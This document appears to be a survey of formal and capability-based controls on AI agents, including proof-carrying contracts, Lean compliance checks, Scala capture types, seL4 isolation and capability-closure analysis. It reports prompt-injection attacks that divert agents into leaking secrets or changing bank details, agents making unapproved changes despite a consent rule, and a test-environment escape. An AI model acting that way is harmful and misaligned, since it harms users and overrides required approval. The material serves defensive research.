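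Hotel Belvedere pays the agency a commission, and the agent tries to book it for €260, well within the budget, without first asking for a rating. Belvedere has no recorded rating of 7 or more, so the obligation is false and no valid proof of it exists. The Airlock rejects the call and returns the reason. The agent then asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock reuses the recorded answer for the same hotel and evidence.

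Later, the agent downloads an email that claims to be from the visa office and asks for the passport to be sent to an unfamiliar address. The agent tries to comply, but the Airlock rejects this call too, because the address does not belong to the consulate. It rejected the calls without detecting either the commission or the trick in the email. This session is an illustration from the paper, not a test with a real agent.

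Finding and checking a proof takes time, and conditions may change in the meantime, so the agent can prove that its call will remain safe for a certain number of steps. While the agent works on the proof, the Airlock runs a control routine that can wait, correct a problem or close the contract. For example, suppose a company gives an agent €1,000 for cloud computing jobs that cost €60 an hour and take up to half an hour to shut down. If the control routine checks once an hour, it can leave the jobs running only while the bill is €910 or less, because the next hour may add €60 and the shutdown another €30.

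### Commitment and completion

Ciliberto and colleagues prove two main guarantees. The first, commitment, is that the contract's clauses hold at every instant from when it starts until it closes, whatever the agent requests and whatever proofs it submits. They prove this one operation at a time. The contract starts only in a state that meets the clauses, and each accepted call and each step of the control routine begins in such a state and passes only through such states.

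This guarantee assumes that the proof checker accepts only valid proofs, the tool models cover everything that can happen, the control routine never breaks the clauses, and the Airlock runs as designed. None of these assumptions concerns the agent's intentions, so the theorem applies whether the agent is careful, confused or malicious. However, the theorem covers only the contract's records, and connecting those records to real hotels and real money requires further assumptions.

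The second guarantee is completion. A contract can end in only one of three ways. It may never start, because its starting conditions were not met. It may settle, but only if the goal held when settlement began. Or it may terminate for an agreed reason, such as a refused visa or the deadline. To claim the €300, the agent must prove that it has booked all three nights and that the visa has been granted. The Airlock then pays without asking the family. This protects the agency from a client who refuses to pay and the family from paying for an unfinished job.

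Neither theorem guarantees that the agent will book a holiday. If it cannot find the proofs it needs, it will book nothing, and the family will get its €300 back after 30 days.

### Proofs compared with permissions

Most existing controls on agents use a permission policy, a fixed set of rules that a program applies to each call. Whoever writes the policy has to make sure in advance that every call it permits is safe. For the travel contract, a policy might cap each night at €600, so that three nights cost at most €1,800 and stay within the family's €2,000 budget. But this policy would reject a plan to spend €900 on the first night and €500 on each of the other two, although the total is €1,900. Under a proof-carrying contract, the agent can choose that plan if it proves before each booking that the total will stay within the budget.

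Ciliberto and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Given the same tool models and the same view, any safe policy permits only calls whose obligation is true. A policy can be stricter than the obligation, but a looser one lets through a call that might break the contract.

The hotel example makes permission policies look worse than they are. A better policy would keep a running total and permit any booking that keeps it at €2,000 or less. For simple payments, the paper's analysis reduces the obligation to this comparison. Similarly, an SMT solver can apply Article 13 of the ePrivacy Directive directly once the shop has recorded the facts, so a proof from the agent would add little.

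Demanding a proof helps more when it is easy to say what must not happen but hard to say which actions could lead to it. Ciliberto and colleagues give driving as an example. Everyone can recognise a crash, but working out every situation in which braking or steering might cause one is much harder, as the researchers who verified the safe-distance formula found. With proof-carrying contracts, nobody has to work this out in advance, because the agent has to justify only the action it wants to take. This works even for clauses so general that no program could decide every case. It is unclear how many of the legal duties that bind AI agents are this difficult.

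### What changes when the rule is a statute

Proof-carrying contracts enforce terms the parties have agreed to, whereas statutes apply regardless of agreement and often protect people who are not party to any contract. The camping shop could still bind its own agent to a contract that includes the email rule, but this would raise two difficulties.

Timing can make a clause false even when the shop has done nothing wrong. Suppose the clause is "nobody who has objected has received marketing". The shop sends a customer a lawful offer on Monday, and she unsubscribes on Tuesday, which makes the clause false. Before a contract starts, the Airlock requires a proof that its control routine can keep the clauses true despite outside changes. No such proof exists for a clause that any customer can break by clicking a link, so the contract could not start. The shop would have to use the temporal-logic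 version of the rule, which forbids marketing only after an objection.

The other difficulty is that the people affected may not have agreed to accept the expert's answers. The family and the travel agency can agree to accept an AI model's hotel ratings, because only they are affected. The shop could appoint the same kind of expert to decide whether a sleeping bag is "similar" to a tent, but neither the customer nor the court that might hear her complaint agreed to accept its answer. Even if the Airlock guaranteed that the agent emailed only people the expert had cleared, the emails could still be unlawful. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that a contract can serve its parties while harming others, and say that deciding which contracts to permit requires institutions outside their system.

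The researchers also report no practical evaluation of the design, though they have published its definitions and proofs in Lean, along with an implementation. They say an evaluation should measure whether contracts capture what people want, whether agents find proofs before their requests expire, and whether the system costs less than other safeguards. The evaluation should also count the useful work that agents complete, since a system could achieve a perfect safety record by rejecting every call.

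### Proofs for financial trades

Financial regulation applies to everyone in the market, and much of it limits amounts. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie and Rashi, 2026) proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol, which would block any trade that Lean cannot prove compliant. As a warning, it cites Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty algorithm lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. The US Market Access Rule now requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits.

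A compliance officer would write a policy in plain English. The paper's example forbids trades that exceed 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle, a theorem-proving AI built by the company Harmonic, would translate the policy into Lean. Suppose a trading agent tries to buy 50,000 shares at $200 each, a $10 million order, and the firm has $80 million available that day. Software between the agent and the market intercepts the order, looks up the available capital and uses Lean to try to prove that $10 million is no more than 10% of $80 million. The limit is $8 million, so there is no proof and the trade does not go through.

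Rashie and Rashi describe a blocked trade as "refuted", but failing to prove that an action complies is different from proving that it does not. The software may not have found a proof that exists. This distinction hardly matters when comparing two numbers, but the protocol would also use failed proofs to write the explanations that US lenders must give people they refuse credit. If the software missed a proof, the explanation would be wrong.

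Prices may also move between the check and the trade. An order worth $7.9 million when it passes the Lean check could cost $8.1 million when it executes. As Ciliberto and colleagues point out, the protocol lacks an argument covering everything that might happen during an action. In their system, the tool model would have to include possible price changes, and the agent would have to prove that the trade stayed within the limit under the worst of them.

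Rashie and Rashi say their protocol takes about five microseconds per verification. The figure comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. Amazon sent test requests to a version of Cedar written in Lean and to another written in Rust. The Lean version took five microseconds per request on average, and the Rust version took seven. These tests measured how quickly a program written in Lean evaluates an access request, not how long it takes to find or check a proof about a trade. Rashie and Rashi say the slow work of finding proofs happens in advance, when the firm sets its policies. But nobody can prove that a particular trade complies until the agent has proposed it.

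The second half of the paper analyzes possible attacks, compares the protocol with two commercial products and proposes a plan for introducing it, but reports no measurements of its own. In the first stage of the plan, the protocol would run alongside human reviewers so that the firm could measure how often Aristotle mistranslates a policy. That error rate is therefore still unknown, yet the paper concludes that firms using the protocol would be "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations". There is public code and an online demonstration, but the paper reports no use by a financial firm.

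Its guarantee is also narrower than that conclusion suggests. Rashie and Rashi write that Aristotle's output is correct "relative to the formalized problem statement", so Aristotle could still formalise the wrong rule. For example, the 10% limit might apply to each trade or to all the day's trades together. If Aristotle formalised a per-trade limit but the officer meant a daily one, the agent could split its $10 million order in two and get a valid proof for each half. Rashie and Rashi call translation the protocol's main weakness. An attacker who caused Aristotle to translate a forbidden action as a permitted one would get the action through Lean's check.

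They also argue that the Market Access Rule does not allow AI-based filters, because even a filter that stops 99.9% of bad trades cannot guarantee compliance. But the passage they quote requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage risk, which is a lower standard than certainty. The rule also requires brokers to have "direct and exclusive control" over these systems, but a broker can have that control over a filter that sometimes makes mistakes.

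### Checking a whole plan in advance

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's plan before work starts. It represents the plan as a graph of steps. A language model reads each step's instructions and writes down what the step needs and what it should produce. Lean then checks that the earlier steps supply everything the later ones need. In one plan for repairing software, the final step had to review evidence from the repair, but each step would run without access to the earlier conversation. Lean detected the missing information before the agent ran.

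The researchers had an AI model write 40 plans and compared three that passed the check with three that failed. Five models used the plans to tackle 50 hard software problems and 100 questions about AI research papers. The models solved 58% of the software problems with plans that passed and 43% with plans that failed. They scored 37% on the research paper questions with plans that passed and 28% with plans that failed. The plans that passed also tended to have more precise instructions and better procedures for retrying failed steps, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from logical consistency. None of the tasks involved legal rules.

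Unlike proof-carrying contracts, the check assumes that the language model can do each step correctly if it has what it needs. A separate part of the system tests this assumption after a run, sometimes by asking another language model to judge the result. The camping shop could use Lean4Agent to confirm that its agent's plan always consults the list of objections before any marketing goes out. But the plan would pass even if the agent then misread the list and emailed someone who had unsubscribed.

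## The case for type systems that reject unlawful programs

Before an agent can prove that an action complies, someone has to write down exactly what compliance means. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao et al., 2026) argues that precise specifications are often unavailable or impractical. It proposes type systems as a "lightweight middle ground" that guarantees less than a full proof but is much easier to use.

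Under the proposal, the agent doesn't call tools one at a time but writes a short program for each step of its task in Scala, a language designed by Martin Odersky. A compiler then checks the program's types. If the check fails, none of the program runs, and the agent receives the error message and can try again. Once a program passes, what the types guarantee holds for every input, including documents and customer records that nobody thought to test.

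Checking a whole program can also catch problems that checking each tool call separately would miss. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a confidential contract and to contact a language model in the cloud. Each call is acceptable by itself, but an agent that sends the contract to the model has leaked it.

### Capture sets and pure functions

Odersky and colleagues built a system called TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types). In it, a capability is an ordinary Scala value, such as a file handle, that a program must hold to affect anything outside itself. Operating systems can also enforce capabilities, but TACIT's compiler checks them before the program starts.

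The compiler records in each type the capabilities that a value can reach, called its capture set. For example, a function that takes text and writes it to a file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`. `String` means text, `Unit` means that the function returns no useful value, and the braces contain the capture set. A function that counts the characters in a text has the type `String -> Int`, with no braces because its capture set is empty. Such a function is called pure. It can compute a result but cannot write a file, use the network or print anything.

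A function's capture set always includes every capability the function uses, but it may also include some that the function never uses in practice. The compiler therefore rejects some harmless programs along with the dangerous ones.

TACIT protects secrets with a wrapper called `Classified`. Suppose the camping shop receives a complaint in which a customer mentions an illness. TACIT gives the agent the complaint inside the wrapper, and the agent can work on it only through a function called `map`, which applies pure functions to the contents:

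```scala
val complaint = readClassified("complaint.txt")

complaint.map(text => text.length)     // accepted
complaint.map(text => println(text))   // rejected
```

The function in the first call to `map` counts characters and is pure, so the compiler accepts it. The function in the second call prints the text, which requires a capability. That capability appears in the function's capture set, and `map` accepts only functions whose capture set is empty. The compiler therefore rejects the program, and the complaint never appears on the screen.

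### Why the secret stays in the wrapper

Even after the accepted call, the agent does not know how long the complaint is, because `map` puts its result in a new wrapper. If the agent prints the wrapper, it sees only a row of asterisks. It might try to cause an error whose message contains the secret, but TACIT catches such errors and returns them as ordinary values, which can stay wrapped. It might also try to stop the compiler from tracking a capability, for example by forcing a value into a different type, but TACIT compiles all agent code in a "safe mode" that forbids the language features needed for this.

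The agent can still use the complaint. It can pass the wrapped text to a second language model, which the shop runs locally and trusts, and get back a wrapped summary. TACIT shows the summary to the user through a separate channel, while the cloud model that powers the agent receives only asterisks.

This protection depends on the compiler, TACIT's library, the software that runs the programs and the local model. The type system cannot ensure, for instance, that the local model clears one document from memory before processing the next. The underlying theory of capture sets has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that safe mode still needs its own soundness argument.

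They also list two kinds of leak that the types do not prevent. One is through a side channel, an indirect signal such as a program's running time. A program could run longer when a secret has a certain property, which would reveal one bit of information about the secret. The other can occur when an agent's program uses an external command to start another program outside Scala. The compiler's guarantees no longer apply there, and the only protection left is the list of commands the agent may run. Odersky and colleagues recommend keeping this list short and running TACIT in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a program can do.

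### Leaks and task scores

To test TACIT, the researchers gave agents a software project with a folder of secrets. Each model faced 131 trials with the secrets in typed wrappers and the same 131 with the secrets as plain text. In 120 of the 131 trials, the material for an ordinary task contained a hidden malicious instruction. In the other 11, the user's own request was malicious.

With typed wrappers, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 leaked a secret in any trial. Without them, Sonnet kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax in 91.6%. The models differed most when the user's request was malicious. Without wrappers, Sonnet kept the secrets in nine of those 11 trials and MiniMax in three.

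A true leak rate of about 2% could still produce 131 trials without a leak, so the claim that secrets never leak depends on the design of the type system. The trials mainly show that the software worked as designed. The wrapper also did not stop the agents from working, since Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with it and MiniMax 90.0%, both higher than without it.

Models lost little general performance, if any, when they wrote typed programs. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote Scala than when they called tools in the usual way. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%, a difference of five problems.

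A later system from the same group, *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), did less well. It lets the agent's code control more of its own operation, such as when to call the model again. With it, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of 392 customer-service tasks, compared with 90.0% using ordinary tool calls, although the paper's abstract describes the two as "on par". A weaker model wrote such poor Scala that the compiler rejected 89% of its programs in one set of tasks, so those programs did neither harm nor useful work.

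Both groups of researchers also used AgentDojo, a standard test of whether attackers can divert an agent. Attacks succeeded in 1 of 1,926 trials against TACIT and in 8 of 1,898 against LACUNA. Against CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks data while a program runs, they also succeeded in 1 of 1,926. With OpenAI's o4-mini, CaMeL completed 81% of the office tasks and TACIT 53%, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1%.

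Zhao and colleagues point out that types cannot stop an attacker from getting an agent to misuse a capability that it needs for its task. They also cannot stop an agent from using such a capability to break the law by mistake. The camping shop's agent must be able to send email, so the problem is how to make some emails impossible without blocking the rest.

### An email function that demands consent

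*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) shows how to make an action impossible until the agent has obtained what the action requires. The paper uses Haskell, whose types also distinguish pure functions from those that affect the outside world. Its example agent compiles a bibliography in which every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that writes to the bibliography accepts only entries of a type called `Trusted`, which the agent can obtain only by fetching them from DBLP. The agent can sort and filter these entries but cannot create its own.

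The shop could treat consent in the same way. Here is a sketch in Scala:

```scala
def withConsent(customer: Customer)(task: Consent^ => Unit): Unit
def sendMarketing(consent: Consent^, offer: Offer): Unit

withConsent(ana)(consent => sendMarketing(consent, sleepingBag)) // accepted
sendMarketing("Ana agreed in March", sleepingBag)                // rejected
```

The function `withConsent` looks up a customer in the shop's records. If she has agreed to marketing and has not objected since, it creates a `Consent` value and runs the task with it. Otherwise the task does not run. The agent cannot create a `Consent` value itself, so the compiler rejects the last line, in which the agent offers a sentence as evidence. `sendMarketing` can email only the address contained in the `Consent` value, so the agent cannot use Ana's consent to email Ben.

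The `^` symbol marks the value as a capability for the compiler to track. TACIT uses the same technique to stop an agent from keeping access to files after a task ends. Here the technique stops the agent from saving a `Consent` value in January and using it after the customer unsubscribes in March. The agent has to call `withConsent` again, which rechecks the records.

The woman who bought a tent last spring never gave consent, so the shop would need a second function for existing customers. It would check that she had a chance to refuse, that she has not objected and that the shop's lawyer has classed the offer as similar to her purchase. It would then create a value of a different type, `ExistingCustomer`. If `sendMarketing` accepts `Consent | ExistingCustomer`, where the bar means "or", the shop can send marketing on either ground, as in Article 13 of the ePrivacy Directive.

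This design prevents an agent from inventing consent, but it does not guarantee that the shop's records are accurate. A `Consent` value shows only that the records contained an agreement when `withConsent` ran.

### Asking before acting

Some duties concern the order of events. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a language in which a programmer can require an agent to request approval before changing any file in a given set. The compiler checks the order across the whole program, including work that one agent delegates to another. If the order depends on something known only at run time, the compiler adds a runtime monitor.

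The ordering rule is too weak for legal consent. It requires the program to ask for approval, but the program needs a separate test to check that the answer was yes. The rule also applies only to the first change, so after one request the program can make any number of changes. If the shop used such a rule for marketing, its agent could ask one customer for consent and then email everyone. The `Consent` value prevents this because every email needs a value for its own recipient.

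*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a software library that enforces a similar rule while the agent is running. An airline's policy requires its agent to get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking, so the library hides the tools for making changes until the customer's latest message contains a "yes". Sikaroudi tested it with simulated customers who at first told the agent to get on with the change and stop asking. An ordinary agent broke the rule in 13 of 50 tasks with GPT-4.1 and in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5. Agents using the library never broke it, and their task success did not differ significantly.

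The result of zero violations was guaranteed, because the same test for "yes" both unlocked the tools and identified violations. The ordinary agent's failures are more informative. In one set of runs with Haiku, the ordinary agent made unapproved changes in 13 tasks, and the benchmark gave eight of those tasks full marks because the bookings ended up as expected. A company that checked only the final bookings would have missed the breaches in those eight tasks.

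Sikaroudi admits that looking for a word is a crude test of consent, since it would accept "yes, but not that one", and recommends a confirmation button instead. A type system has the same problem, because the compiler can require a `Consent` value but someone still has to decide what counts as consent.

### Types with conditions attached

Many legal limits are numerical, and ordinary types are too coarse for them. A refinement type adds a logical condition to an ordinary type. For example, the Lean-Agent Protocol's limit on trades, 10% of the firm's available daily capital, could become the type

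$$\text{PermittedOrder} = \{\, o : \text{Order} \mid \text{value}(o) \leq 0.1 \times \text{capital} \,\}$$

This type consists of the orders $o$ that meet the condition after the bar. If the function that places trades accepts only a *PermittedOrder*, an agent cannot use it to place an order above the limit.

The compiler usually does not know these amounts in advance, so it checks that the agent's program will compare the order with the limit when it runs, and will place the trade only if the order is within the limit.

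Refinement types already exist in tools such as Liquid Haskell and F\*. In *First-Class Refinement Types for Scala*, Bovel, Kunčak and Odersky (2026) add them to Scala in a prototype compiler and use Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, to prove that the core of their design is sound. Zhao and colleagues list using refinement types in agents' programs as future work.

### Checking a skill before an agent loads it

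Companies also give agents skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts for a particular job. A skill may come from a stranger, so its user needs to know what it can do. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes three checks for skills that come with a manifest, a list of the capabilities they need.

The first check is abstract interpretation, which analyses the scripts without running them. It replaces exact values with summaries, such as "any address under example.com", and works out everything each script might do. A sound analysis may report effects that never occur, but it cannot miss any that do. In Metere's example, the manifest for a skill that summarises web pages lists network access and reading saved pages, but the analysis finds that the skill's script also writes files. The operator must then add file writing to the manifest or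 change the script.

Scripts are only half of a skill, because the language model also makes tool calls of its own. Metere uses a refinement type for these. The function that carries out tool calls accepts only

$$\{\, e : \text{ToolCall} \mid \text{capability}(e) \in \text{Manifest} \,\}$$

so a call that needs an undeclared capability cannot reach any tool.

The last check, bounded model checking, searches every possible sequence of calls up to a fixed length for one in which something changes in the world without a matching approved call in the log. The skill's supplier attaches the results of all three checks, and the user's software repeats the checks when it loads the skill, much as a host rechecks a program in proof-carrying code.

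The published software is simpler than the theory. It searches scripts for known text patterns instead of using full abstract interpretation, so it can miss effects that no pattern covers. It also checks tool calls at run time, without a refinement type checker. For the third check, it goes through the sequences one by one, which Metere considers feasible for up to eight calls. The paper's worked example uses an SMT solver to cover 100 calls with three capabilities, which would otherwise require checking more than $10^{60}$ sequences one by one. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a similar check of scripts against declared capabilities, but describes run-time enforcement only as a design.

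Even a complete check would show only that a skill stays within its manifest. A skill that declares "send email" can pass the check and still send unlawful marketing.

### Which duties fit in a type

Capture sets suit confidentiality because they track where information may go, which is mostly what the duty is about. The `Classified` wrapper also allows exceptions through a function that reveals the contents to anyone who holds a particular capability. The shop could give this capability to the employee who answers customers' requests for their own data. Someone has to settle the legal question of who should hold it before the compiler can help.

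Type systems also suit duties to obtain something before acting, such as a customer's consent, a manager's approval or proof of age. The shop can make the consent, approval or proof a required argument of the function that performs the action.

Type systems are better at preventing forbidden actions than at ensuring that required ones happen on time. For example, a type system can only partly enforce the duty to report a personal data breach within 72 hours. A programmer could require the function that handles breaches to return a notification, so that it could not finish normally without producing one. But the function might crash or run for a week, or the agent might never call it.

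Proportionality and fairness do not fit into a type system. To decide whether a measure is proportionate, someone has to weigh its purpose against its harm and consider whether something less intrusive would work. Fairness often depends on how an organisation treats different people across thousands of decisions, while a type check covers one program. A programmer could write a function that requires a `ProportionalityAssessment`, but the compiler would confirm only that an assessment existed. An agent that wrote its own assessment could write whatever it needed to proceed.

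Odersky and colleagues say that their system does not prevent wrong answers. An agent can misunderstand a document or make a logical error in a program that passes every check. This limit matters even for the duties best suited to type checking. Suppose the shop's agent has a second function for sending delivery updates, which needs no `Consent` value because these are not marketing. If the function accepts free text, the agent could add the sleeping-bag offer to a delivery update, and the program would still compile because the offer and the delivery date are both text. The shop could replace the free text with fixed templates, but the agent could then no longer write delivery updates in its own words.

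## The case for limiting what an agent has the power to do

Some researchers would control agents mainly by limiting what each one has the power to do. An agent that cannot write free text to customers cannot hide an advertisement in a delivery update. An agent without the power to make payments cannot make an unlawful one, even if it is careless or follows instructions that a criminal planted in an email. Nobody has to predict the agent's behaviour or interpret its reasoning to be sure of this.

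The limits take the form of capabilities. Unlike TACIT's compiler, an operating system can enforce them on a program in any language, even if an attacker wrote the program.

### Starting from no power at all

Most computers control access by user identity. Each file or service has a list of permitted users, and a program normally runs with all the powers of the user who started it. An agent running under the shop owner's account can therefore read every file and pay every bill that the owner can, even if its task is to answer one customer's question.

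Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, defend the object-capability model, in which a program starts with no power over anything outside itself. It can use a resource or send a message to another program only through a capability that it has received. This makes it practical to follow the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer stated in 1974. Under this principle, as quoted by Seamons (2017), every program should "operate using the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job".

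Programs can pass capabilities on. If Alice has a capability for Carol, she can give Bob one only if she also has a capability for Bob, because otherwise she has no way to send him anything. If no chain of capabilities connects Bob to Carol at the start, delegation can never create one. Someone who distrusts Bob can therefore check the connections before anything runs to make sure he can't reach Carol.

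### A delegation chain

Suppose the shop's mailing program holds the only capability for the mail server. On Monday it creates a capability $M_1$ for a campaign agent. $M_1$ lets the agent send one sleeping-bag offer to each of the 300 people who have agreed to marketing, and it expires on Friday. The campaign agent wants a translation agent to handle the 20 German speakers among them, so it creates $M_2$, which covers only those 20. The translation agent then gives a helper $M_3$, which covers one customer, Ana.

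Each of these capabilities leads to a small forwarding program. When the helper uses $M_3$, the forwarder checks the message against its own limit and passes it to $M_2$, which does the same and passes it to $M_1$, which passes it to the mail server. The message goes out only if all three accept it. If $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ are the sets of messages that the three forwarders accept, then

$$\text{Power}(M_3) = L_1 \cap L_2 \cap L_3 \subseteq L_1 \cap L_2 \subseteq L_1$$

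where $\cap$ means "in both sets". If the translation agent cheats and creates a forwarder that accepts any address, a message to someone outside the 20 still has to pass through $M_2$, which refuses it. Security engineers call this narrowing attenuation.

Miller and colleagues argue that an owner can revoke a capability by switching off the forwarder. They are replying to critics who have often claimed that revocation is impossible because nobody can take a capability away from the program that holds it. When Ana unsubscribes on Tuesday, the mailing program removes her from the list in $M_1$. The helper still holds $M_3$, but using it now achieves nothing. The mailing program can do this without any information about the helper.

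Revoking permissions is harder when an agent can save its state and resume later, because the saved state may include permissions since revoked. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software in which a revocation overrides any permissions an agent restores from a saved copy. The software also separates the tools an agent can see from those it may use, so an agent that learns a new skill can request more tools without gaining permission to use them. All 33 tasks in the main evaluation succeeded without an unauthorised effect. However, the software runs on an ordinary operating system, and Zhang does not claim that it isolates agents as strongly as a kernel could.

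### Agents on a verified kernel

Any limit is only as reliable as the code that enforces it. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment through a flaw in the program that provided its only connection to the outside. Containers, the usual way to isolate agents, depend on far more code than anyone can verify.

Alhindi therefore ran agents on seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines that controls every access through capabilities. Researchers have used the proof checker Isabelle to prove that seL4's code meets its specification. They have also proved that a program running on it can change only what its capabilities give it authority over and learn only what they let it read. The proofs assume that the hardware works and the system starts correctly, and they do not cover leaks through timing.

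The test system is a team of five agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. A coordinator talks to the user, and the other four read email, check invoices, approve payments and make payments. Each agent and each tool runs in its own isolated compartment. An agent calls a tool through a channel, a capability that the kernel checks on every call. The email agent's only channel is to the inbox, so no email can make it pay anybody.

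Where a whole tool would give an agent too much power, Alhindi split the tool into functions, each with its own channel. The approval agent can reach only the bank's "approve" function and the payment agent only its "pay" function, so neither can make a payment alone. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, recommended this kind of separation for sensitive actions. Two agents pass work to each other through memory that only they share. If an agent tries to write where it isn't allowed to, the kernel stops it and the other agents keep running.

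Alhindi measured the effect on attacks using the banking and Slack suites of AgentDojo, running 249 attack cases and 37 ordinary tasks three times each. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini chose the agent's actions. The agent held a capability for every function in one configuration, and only those its task needed in the other. The model saw descriptions of every function in both.

| Outcome | Every function | Only the task's functions |
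|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 48% | 7% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |

Since the model received the same text each time, the capabilities must account for most of the fall in successful attacks. Moving the agent to seL4 without limiting it made little difference to the 52% success rate that attacks had on an ordinary computer. The fall in completed tasks was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks the test could easily have missed a real loss of ten percentage points.

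The 7% also depends on the model's mistakes, since a model that falls for an attack sometimes fails to carry it out properly. Alhindi therefore replaced the model with a script that made every call an attack needed, as an attacker in full control of the agent would. The kernel blocked 73% of these attacks. The other 27%, like all the attacks that succeeded in the main test, used only functions that the user's task required.

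Both results are a best case because the permissions came from AgentDojo's reference solutions, which show exactly which functions each task needs. A company that sets permissions before it knows the task would probably grant more, and more attacks could then succeed. seL4's proofs also do not cover the test setup, in which Alhindi ran a debugging version of the kernel on simulated hardware. Researchers are still verifying the software that sets up the compartments.

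### Checking a team's combined authority

Limiting each agent separately leaves a gap, because agents can send each other messages. An email agent that cannot make payments can still repeat what it has read to an agent that can.

Under Meta's Rule of Two, a rule of thumb for single agents, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things: read material from outsiders, see private data, and change something or send something out. An outsider could steer an agent that can do all three into leaking or misusing the data.

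Alhindi applies the rule to a whole team before it starts. On seL4, the system's description lists every compartment, channel and shared area of memory, and the kernel allows nothing else. From this, a program works out where text can travel. Text can pass from one agent to another if one of them writes to memory, or to a tool, that the other reads. Let $R(U)$ be the agents that outsiders' text can reach, $R(P)$ those that private data can reach, and $C$ those that can change something or send something out. The team breaks the rule if

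$$R(U) \cap R(P) \cap C \neq \varnothing$$

which means that at least one agent is in all three sets.

All five agents in the accounts team follow the rule when the program checks each one alone, but four of them break it as part of the team. Text from an email can pass through the invoice agent to the coordinator, which can change suppliers' bank details. The text can also reach the approval and payment agents through notes the invoice agent writes in a shared ledger.

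Alhindi then ran the team 40 times with a malicious email in the inbox. The coordinator changed a supplier's account in 7 runs. No money was lost, because the team had approved each invoice before the change, but the next payment would have gone to the new account.

Alhindi replaced the team's email agent with a simple program that contains no language model. The program extracts the supplier, invoice number, order number and total from each email and discards everything else. In 40 runs of the new team, no account changed. A difference of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, although the experiment covered only one team, one email and one model.

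The redesign works because the team needs only a few facts from each invoice. Agents that answer complaints have to read what customers write, so their designer would have to remove their access to private data or their power to act. The check also works only if the team stays the same after it starts, which rules out agents that create other agents as they work.

### Harmless powers that add up

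Agents can also become dangerous together without anyone deceiving them. Suppose one of the shop's agents can read the full customer list but cannot send email, while another can email any address it receives but has no list. Neither can send marketing to everyone who has unsubscribed on its own, but they can do so if the first passes the list to the second.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a general method for finding such combinations. Here a "capability" is an ability, such as reading a database, and not an unforgeable reference. Someone first writes rules that state which abilities together produce another. For the shop, one rule would be

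$$\{\text{ReadList}, \text{SendEmail}\} \rightarrow \{\text{MassMarketing}\}$$

A program starts with a team's abilities, applies every rule whose conditions the team meets, adds the results and repeats until nothing new appears. The final set is the team's closure. A team is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. An agent with only *ReadList* is safe, and so is one with only *SendEmail*, but the closure of the two together contains *MassMarketing*, which is forbidden. This example proves that two safe agents can form an unsafe team. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades, and describes the contribution as a precise method for AI agents.

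The method lists every minimal dangerous combination of abilities in advance. A team is unsafe exactly when its members' pooled abilities include one of these combinations, so checking whether an agent may join is quick once the list exists.

Spera also analysed 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several abilities at once. An automatic rule identified many of these steps, and Spera has not finished testing the rule against independent data. Most of these steps are also harmless, such as booking a flight, which may require both a price and a visa check. The figure therefore does not show how often real agents form dangerous combinations.

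Spera (2026), in *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure*, applies the method to a telephone company whose agents must not export customers' accounts in bulk. Being able to read both billing records and payment records makes bulk export possible. The paper treats the billing agent and the payment agent as unsafe only in combination. But under its own rules, any agent that can classify a request and look up a customer can then read both kinds of record. Both agents have those two abilities, so each is unsafe alone, and the paper's list of dangerous combinations is incomplete. Applying the rules by machine would have exposed the mistake.

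Alhindi's map is more dependable in this respect because it comes from the description that the kernel enforces. Spera's method can find more kinds of danger, but only those that somebody has written a rule for.

### Recording who used a capability

A capability works for whoever holds it, much like a train ticket. This is a problem for accountability because a record of its use does not show who used it.

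On seL4, a capability for calling a tool can carry a badge, a number fixed when the capability is created. The kernel delivers the badge with every call, and the caller cannot change it. Alhindi gave each agent its own badges, so an agent cannot act in another's name even if an attacker controls it. The bank can therefore record which agent approved a payment without relying on what the agent claims.

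A badge identifies only the program that made the call. When the coordinator changed the supplier's account, its badge would have identified the coordinator, although the instruction came from an email and passed through two other agents.

*Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (Miller, Donnelley and Karp, 2007) proposed Horton, a protocol that assigns responsibility whenever one party gives another access. Suppose a marketing agency's agent can use the shop's mail service and wants a freelance translator's agent to use it too. If the agency's agent handed over its own access, the shop would record the translator's messages as the agency's. Under Horton, the agency's agent instead asks the shop to create a separate access point for the translator, and the shop logs every message sent through it under the translator's name. If the translator's agent sends unlawful marketing, the shop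 can cut it off while the agency's agent keeps working.

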